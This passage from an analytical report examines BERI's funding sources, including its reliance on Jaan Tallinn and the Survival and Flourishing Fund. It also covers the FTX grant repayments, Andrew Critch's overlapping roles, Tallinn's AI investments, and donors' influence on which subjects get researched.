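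BERI names donors only with their permission. American charities do not have to disclose most donors' names, but foundations and other charities report the grants they pay. Grantable added up these tax records and found $19.6 million in payments to BERI between 2020 and 2024, including $12.9 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Many donors hold donor-advised funds at that foundation, so its name does not reveal whose money it was. SFF's table is more informative than the tax records because it usually names the original donor.

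### The case for each system

University rules protect people who have no say in how a laboratory spends its money, such as students, volunteers in experiments and staff with less power than the professor. A professor who believes a purchase is urgent may be wrong about whether it is safe or fair. A university also has specialists in employment law, data protection and research ethics, and it will probably still exist in twenty years to answer for its decisions. BERI has a three-member board and depends on a few administrators to cover all of these subjects.

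BERI has described its purpose as helping groups do things that are "difficult or impossible" through university administration. Some of these things are difficult only because an office is slow, and there BERI's help is a clear gain. Others are difficult because the university decided to limit them, for example to control travel costs or to keep sensitive data off outside companies' computers. In those cases, BERI's help may let a professor avoid a rule that exists for a good reason.

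The case for BERI is strongest for small purchases. The staff time needed to approve a $50 software subscription can cost a university more than the subscription, and FHI's 308 emails over one small grant are an extreme example. A private donor who has agreed to general support may reasonably accept a little more risk of waste to avoid this overhead.

University procedures can also limit who can apply for funding. The University of Southern California's *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* allowed only one application from the university in 2025, and only faculty could lead it. Researchers had to enter an internal competition that closed on 28 March, five weeks before SFF's deadline. SFF lets several laboratories at one university apply separately, so the limit was probably the university's choice. It would have kept a good second proposal from reaching SFF's recommenders.

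BERI is a good choice for a subscription, a workshop or two months of programming, where delay is the main danger and a mistake would be easy to correct. A university is usually better for an employee who will stay for years, particularly one who needs a visa or will supervise students. BERI may be able to buy a computing cluster sooner than a university can, but the university has to house it, power it and secure its network, so university staff need to be involved before BERI places the order.

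## Dependence on one donor and conflicts of interest

A laboratory that uses BERI to avoid its university's delays still depends on a few donors. Tallinn is the most important donor for many groups. He has also invested in AI companies. Andrew Critch, who has advised him on his giving, helped create both SFF and BERI.

### How much of BERI's income comes from Tallinn

Tallinn and SFF had supplied about half of BERI's income by July 2022, but that share overstates how much the university work depended on them because it includes roughly $5 million that Tallinn donated in 2017, mostly for BERI to give away. Without that donation, their share was about 30% and Open Philanthropy's was about 28%, based on the EA Forum's figures.

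For later years, readers can compare BERI's income in the tax filings on Siviq with the awards from Tallinn for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists BERI as the receiving charity.

| Year | BERI's income | Tallinn's SFF awards through BERI | Awards as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,796,484 | $1,349,000 | 48% |
| 2022 | $6,862,246 | $328,000 | 5% |
| 2023 | $7,268,852 | $1,708,000 | 23% |
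| 2024 | $5,758,271 | $411,000 | 7% |

Over the four years, the awards come to about 17% of BERI's income. The yearly percentages are less precise, because BERI may receive an award the year after SFF recommends it. In 2021, for example, Founders Pledge paid BERI $1,596,000, according to Grantable, which equals Tallinn's awards for that year plus the $247,000 from SFF's last round of 2020.

Tallinn may also have given to BERI outside SFF's rounds. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid BERI about $12.2 million over these four years on behalf of donors not named in the tax records. Some of this money must have been Open Philanthropy's, but if all of it had been Tallinn's, he and Founders Pledge would together have supplied about two-thirds of BERI's income. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million for BERI in this period, including two grants worth $2,641,368 for MATS, and Good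 Ventures' own foundation paid only $307,000 of that. If the rest came through the Silicon Valley foundation, Tallinn's share of BERI's income was at most about 44%, unless he also used other funds.

BERI would lose between a sixth and two-fifths of its income if Tallinn stopped giving. It could probably survive, though with fewer staff. A group whose BERI money comes only from Tallinn is much more exposed, because BERI holds most of its money for particular groups and cannot move it to a group that has lost its donor.

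### Promising a post for several years

Tallinn's outright awards through BERI recovered to $990,000 in 2025 and were $950,000 in 2026. Awards for a single group can vary much more than this total, and those for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity fell. An employee's salary has to come from a particular group's money.

Suppose a professor wants to hire an engineer for three years, at $150,000 a year including taxes and benefits. SFF recommends a grant of $150,000, and the professor hopes for the same in each of the next two rounds. BERI can promise the engineer one year. To promise three, it would have to be willing to find the other $300,000 itself. At the end of 2023, BERI had $697,155 in unrestricted funds, enough to guarantee two such posts, but not three, across all the groups it served.

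The professor could instead wait for a larger award and spend it slowly. An award of $450,000 could pay for one engineer for three years instead of three engineers for one year. This is the best answer to the complaint about irregular awards, and BERI seems to hold money for future work, since its restricted funds at the end of 2023 came to $5.4 million, about nine months of spending at that year's rate. But the professor would get less done in the first year, and this approach doesn't help a group that receives $57,000.

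Matching pledges add to the uncertainty. In 2026, SFF recommended that Tallinn give $1.74 million through BERI, but $786,000 of that depended on the groups raising money elsewhere. Almost four-fifths of the ILINA Program's recommended funding was conditional in this way. BERI cannot safely offer anyone a contract that relies on money another donor has yet to match.

Tallinn's pledge for 2020 to 2024 gave the field some security, but it covered his giving as a whole, so any one laboratory could still get nothing. Since the pledge ended, even the total has depended on what he decides each year.

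### The FTX money

One of BERI's donors has already collapsed. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a grant-making body, the Future Fund, in February 2022, and by July BERI had received $100,000 from it. In November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. Prosecutors accused FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

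When an American company goes bankrupt, the people collecting money for its creditors can try to recover gifts it made in the preceding years. A charity may have to repay a gift even if it had no reason to suspect the donor, because it gave the company nothing of equal value in return. BERI returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. Its tax filing for 2023 includes $389,745 in returned grant funds but does not name the donor. The timing suggests the donor was FTX, though the sum is nearly four times the $100,000 on the EA Forum's list.

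Repayment is easiest for a charity that has not spent the money. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, wrote in *Funding from FTX* that its decision to return its grant was straightforward because it still had most of the money and other supporters would fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. A group that has paid a student's stipend can't reasonably ask for it back, so it has to repay the donor with money it had meant for something else.

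Universities faced the same problem. ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, describes university researchers who never received the money FTX had promised, and others who tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. Stanford also decided to return its FTX gifts (Pollard and Randles, 2023). A donor's collapse is therefore a risk whether the money goes through a university or through BERI, but a large university can repay a few hundred thousand dollars much more easily than BERI can.

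Tallinn's wealth could fall quickly, which is a more relevant danger than a repeat of FTX, since nobody has accused him of anything similar. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency in 2020, and the value of his stake in Anthropic depends on how one company performs. If prices fell, groups might not have to repay past gifts, but they might get no new ones.

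### What Moskovitz changes

In 2026 SFF recommended $2,065,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for BERI and the groups it serves, more than two-thirds of the unconditional money that BERI was to receive in that round. This included $328,000 for BERI itself, which can help pay for staff who serve every group.

However, he was already one of BERI's main supporters through Open Philanthropy, so his entry into SFF only gave BERI another way to reach an existing donor. If he now gives through SFF instead of Open Philanthropy, BERI may be no better off. He and Tallinn also rely on the same recommenders in SFF's main round, so a group that fails to interest the panel can lose both donors.

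Laboratories that receive SFF money directly have gained much less. Universities were the receiving charities for about $1.05 million in 2026, and Moskovitz supplied only $53,000 of it. Nearly half of his share went to a mathematics conference in Estonia and the rest to a laboratory at Cornell. About 95% of the money for universities still came from Tallinn, including a $40,000 matching pledge.

The change is also only one round old. Two donors are safer than one if their wealth comes from different sources and each would cover the other's cuts, but neither has publicly promised to do so. A three-year grant from one donor would be more useful to a professor than a one-year grant from two.

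### Critch's overlapping roles

Critch co-founded BERI, advised Tallinn, established SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-Process. He is BERI's president and chairs its board. He worked full-time at CHAI, which Tallinn funded, and still works there part-time. In the first round of 2021, SFF recommended $898,000 of Tallinn's money for Critch's work at CHAI.

In the same round, SFF also recommended $1.1 million from Tallinn for groups that would receive it through BERI, and $1.2 million from him for the Center for Applied Rationality, another charity that Critch had co-founded. Together with the award for Critch's research, these amounts made up about a third of the $9.5 million that SFF recommended from Tallinn in the round.

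Critch did not necessarily gain from all of these grants. BERI reported paying him nothing in 2023, for about an hour's work a week, and its share of the 2021 money was for groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality but may no longer have had a say there. The award for his own research is a more serious potential conflict of interest, because he had helped design the process that recommended it.

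SFF disclosed the connection. Its table names Critch as the person whose work the award would support, and its biography of him lists his roles at CHAI, BERI and SFF. Neither states whether he recused himself from decisions about the award.

SFF's conflict rules are clearest for recommenders. In the second round of 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts and the panel voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to the applicant. Oliver Habryka was on that panel when SFF recommended $880,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs. Under the rules, only the other recommenders could direct that money.

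This prevents recommenders from paying themselves, but their colleagues may still find it awkward to turn them down. Outsiders also can't check the conflicts of anonymous recommenders, and in that round only three recommenders made their names public.

A person can influence an award without being a recommender, for example by advising the donor on which recommenders to appoint or how much to trust them. The panel's rules would not cover this. If Critch gave Tallinn such advice in early 2021, he could have affected his own award without discussing it. No public record shows whether he did.

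BERI's bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy. BERI told the tax authorities that its directors and senior staff disclose their interests every year, and that in 2023 two of its three board members were independent and it made no grants to related people. Such policies usually require a board member with an interest in a decision to declare it and abstain from the vote. If Critch did so, the other two board members would decide. But his 2021 award went to the UC Berkeley Foundation, so BERI's policy would not have applied to it.

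In Critch's defence, the money was Tallinn's, and Tallinn knew about Critch's roles. A private donor may support the research of someone he trusts, and AI safety was so small a field in 2021 that the people who understood it best often ran organisations that needed money. One conflict also ended in 2019, when BERI separated from Tallinn's grant-making and stopped choosing which charities got his money. Since 2023, Ethan Ashkie has run Survival and Flourishing Corp, which operates SFF's software and grant rounds.

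This defence rebuts any suggestion that Critch misled Tallinn, but it does not resolve other applicants' concern about fairness. They compete for the same money, and they spend time on SFF's forms because they expect a fair evaluation. When SFF makes an award to someone who has helped to run or design the process, it could reassure other applicants by publishing a short note that names who stepped aside from which decisions.

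It is unclear whether the $297,000 award for Berkeley's HealthcareAI project in 2026 is another example. Critch has a part-time post at CHAI and is now chief executive of the similarly named HealthcareAgents, a company that promotes early access for patients to healthcare that uses AI. These connections do not establish that he leads the project or benefits from it. SFF does not name the project's leader, and at least two other researchers connected with CHAI work on AI and health. The money was for the university, not for Critch's company.

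### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Kahn describes him as an early backer of OpenAI too, but OpenAI began as a non-profit, so his support may have been a gift. In May 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. By then he was funding university research on AI safety through SFF.

These investments give him a financial interest in how people see AI companies. Research that makes AI systems more reliable could help Anthropic sell its models, and so could a widespread belief that its approach to safety works. A study that found serious faults in the models could hurt sales. University groups also train people AI companies may want to hire.

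Tallinn gave money to Faculty, a British AI company that he partly owned, with just under 9% of its shares in 2020. He gave it 350 ether, worth about $434,000, in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins, worth about $316,000, in March 2020, for research on making current AI systems fair, private and easier to understand. He told Kahn that similar methods might make it safer to deploy systems smarter than people. Even if the gifts had raised Faculty's value by their full $750,000, his shares would have gained less than $70,000. Such gifts are a poor way to make a profit, though a donor can have mixed motives without expecting one.

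Tallinn has also expressed doubts about his investment in Anthropic. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that he valued the company's emphasis on safety but was not sure that it, or anyone else, should be building such dangerous technology. His call for a moratorium on training further models goes against his interest as a shareholder, since it would stop Anthropic from developing its main product.

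Some of his giving also goes against that interest, which makes it less likely that he is using his donations to protect Anthropic from scrutiny. In 2026 SFF recommended $1,017,000 of his money for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections in which leading AI companies would check one another for security risks before releasing their models.

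Evidence that Tallinn had influenced research, rather than only owned shares, might include a grant condition that let him review results, pressure on a professor to delay a paper, or the loss of an award soon after a group criticised Anthropic. No such case is publicly known for the university groups he has funded. General support also makes direct interference harder, because a professor who has received the money does not need his approval for the next project.

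The appearance of influence can still do harm. Readers may reasonably give less weight to a sound study that favours Anthropic if the laboratory behind it relies on money from one of the company's largest early investors. Researchers can help by disclosing both the donor and his holdings, as medical researchers often disclose ties to drug companies.

Funding through BERI makes this disclosure less likely to happen by default. A paper may thank BERI without naming the donor, or may not mention BERI at all. SFF's table helps readers connect the paper to the donor, but only for grants that SFF recommended. Adding Moskovitz as a donor does not remove the conflict of interest, because he also invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

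### Donors and the choice of subject

A donor can shape a field without interfering in anyone's research. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, raised this concern about existential risk research. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which Tallinn had funded.

Cremer and Kemp argued that one outlook, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominated the field. It held that humanity should use technology to transform itself, that a future with more happy people in it is better, and that the very long-term future matters most. They thought that few people shared this outlook and that it could justify dangerous policies, because someone who expects trillions of future lives may accept extreme measures now to protect them. They wanted researchers to study how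 humanity might die out separately from what kind of future would be best, and wanted a much wider range of people to help decide which risks to take.

In a post published with the paper, Cremer and Kemp described an unusually bitter reception from colleagues who had read drafts. Some senior scholars had urged them not to publish, partly for fear that they or their institutes would lose money. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. They named Open Philanthropy, not Tallinn or SFF, as the funder causing concern, and acknowledged that they did not know whether the fears were justified.

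Their account is hard to check because they did not name the people involved. But the problem they describe can exist even if every funder is tolerant. A young researcher who believes that criticism will cost her a grant may choose another subject, and the funder will never know. This is more likely in a field with only two or three large donors, because a researcher who offends one has few others to turn to.

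Some readers replied that reviewers had objected to weak arguments, and that the authors had mistaken this for hostility to criticism. Others thought the authors had combined views that many researchers hold separately. For example, a person can want to prevent human extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, without any view about trillions of future people. These replies weaken the paper's description of the field, but they don't settle whether the authors' colleagues were afraid of losing money.

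SFF's preference for general support partly addresses the concern. A professor with an unrestricted award can change research topics, publish criticism of Tallinn's priorities or fund a student who disagrees with him.

This freedom begins only after SFF has chosen the professor. Suppose 20 professors apply and five of them think AI is likely to cause human extinction. If the recommenders fund only those five, and each uses the money to train three students, the field gains 15 researchers taught by people with that view, even though the fund has not told anyone what to study. The other professors may also notice who was funded and describe their work differently the next year.

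Tallinn's priorities guide SFF's recommenders, but the rules let them support applications outside those priorities, and each can direct the money that the donors allot without the others' consent. Recipients have become more varied since 2021, when most of the money in one round went to organisations identified with effective altruism. In 2024 SFF recommended $75,000 for ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and it has supported several university researchers who study inequality or other present harms of AI.

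SFF last funded Kemp's institute by name shortly before he and Cremer published. This is weak evidence that SFF prefers a particular outlook, because the institute may not have applied again and SFF later supported an AI programme that draws on its researchers. A better test would compare the applicants SFF funded with those it rejected, preferably with names and affiliations removed, but SFF does not list the applicants it rejects.
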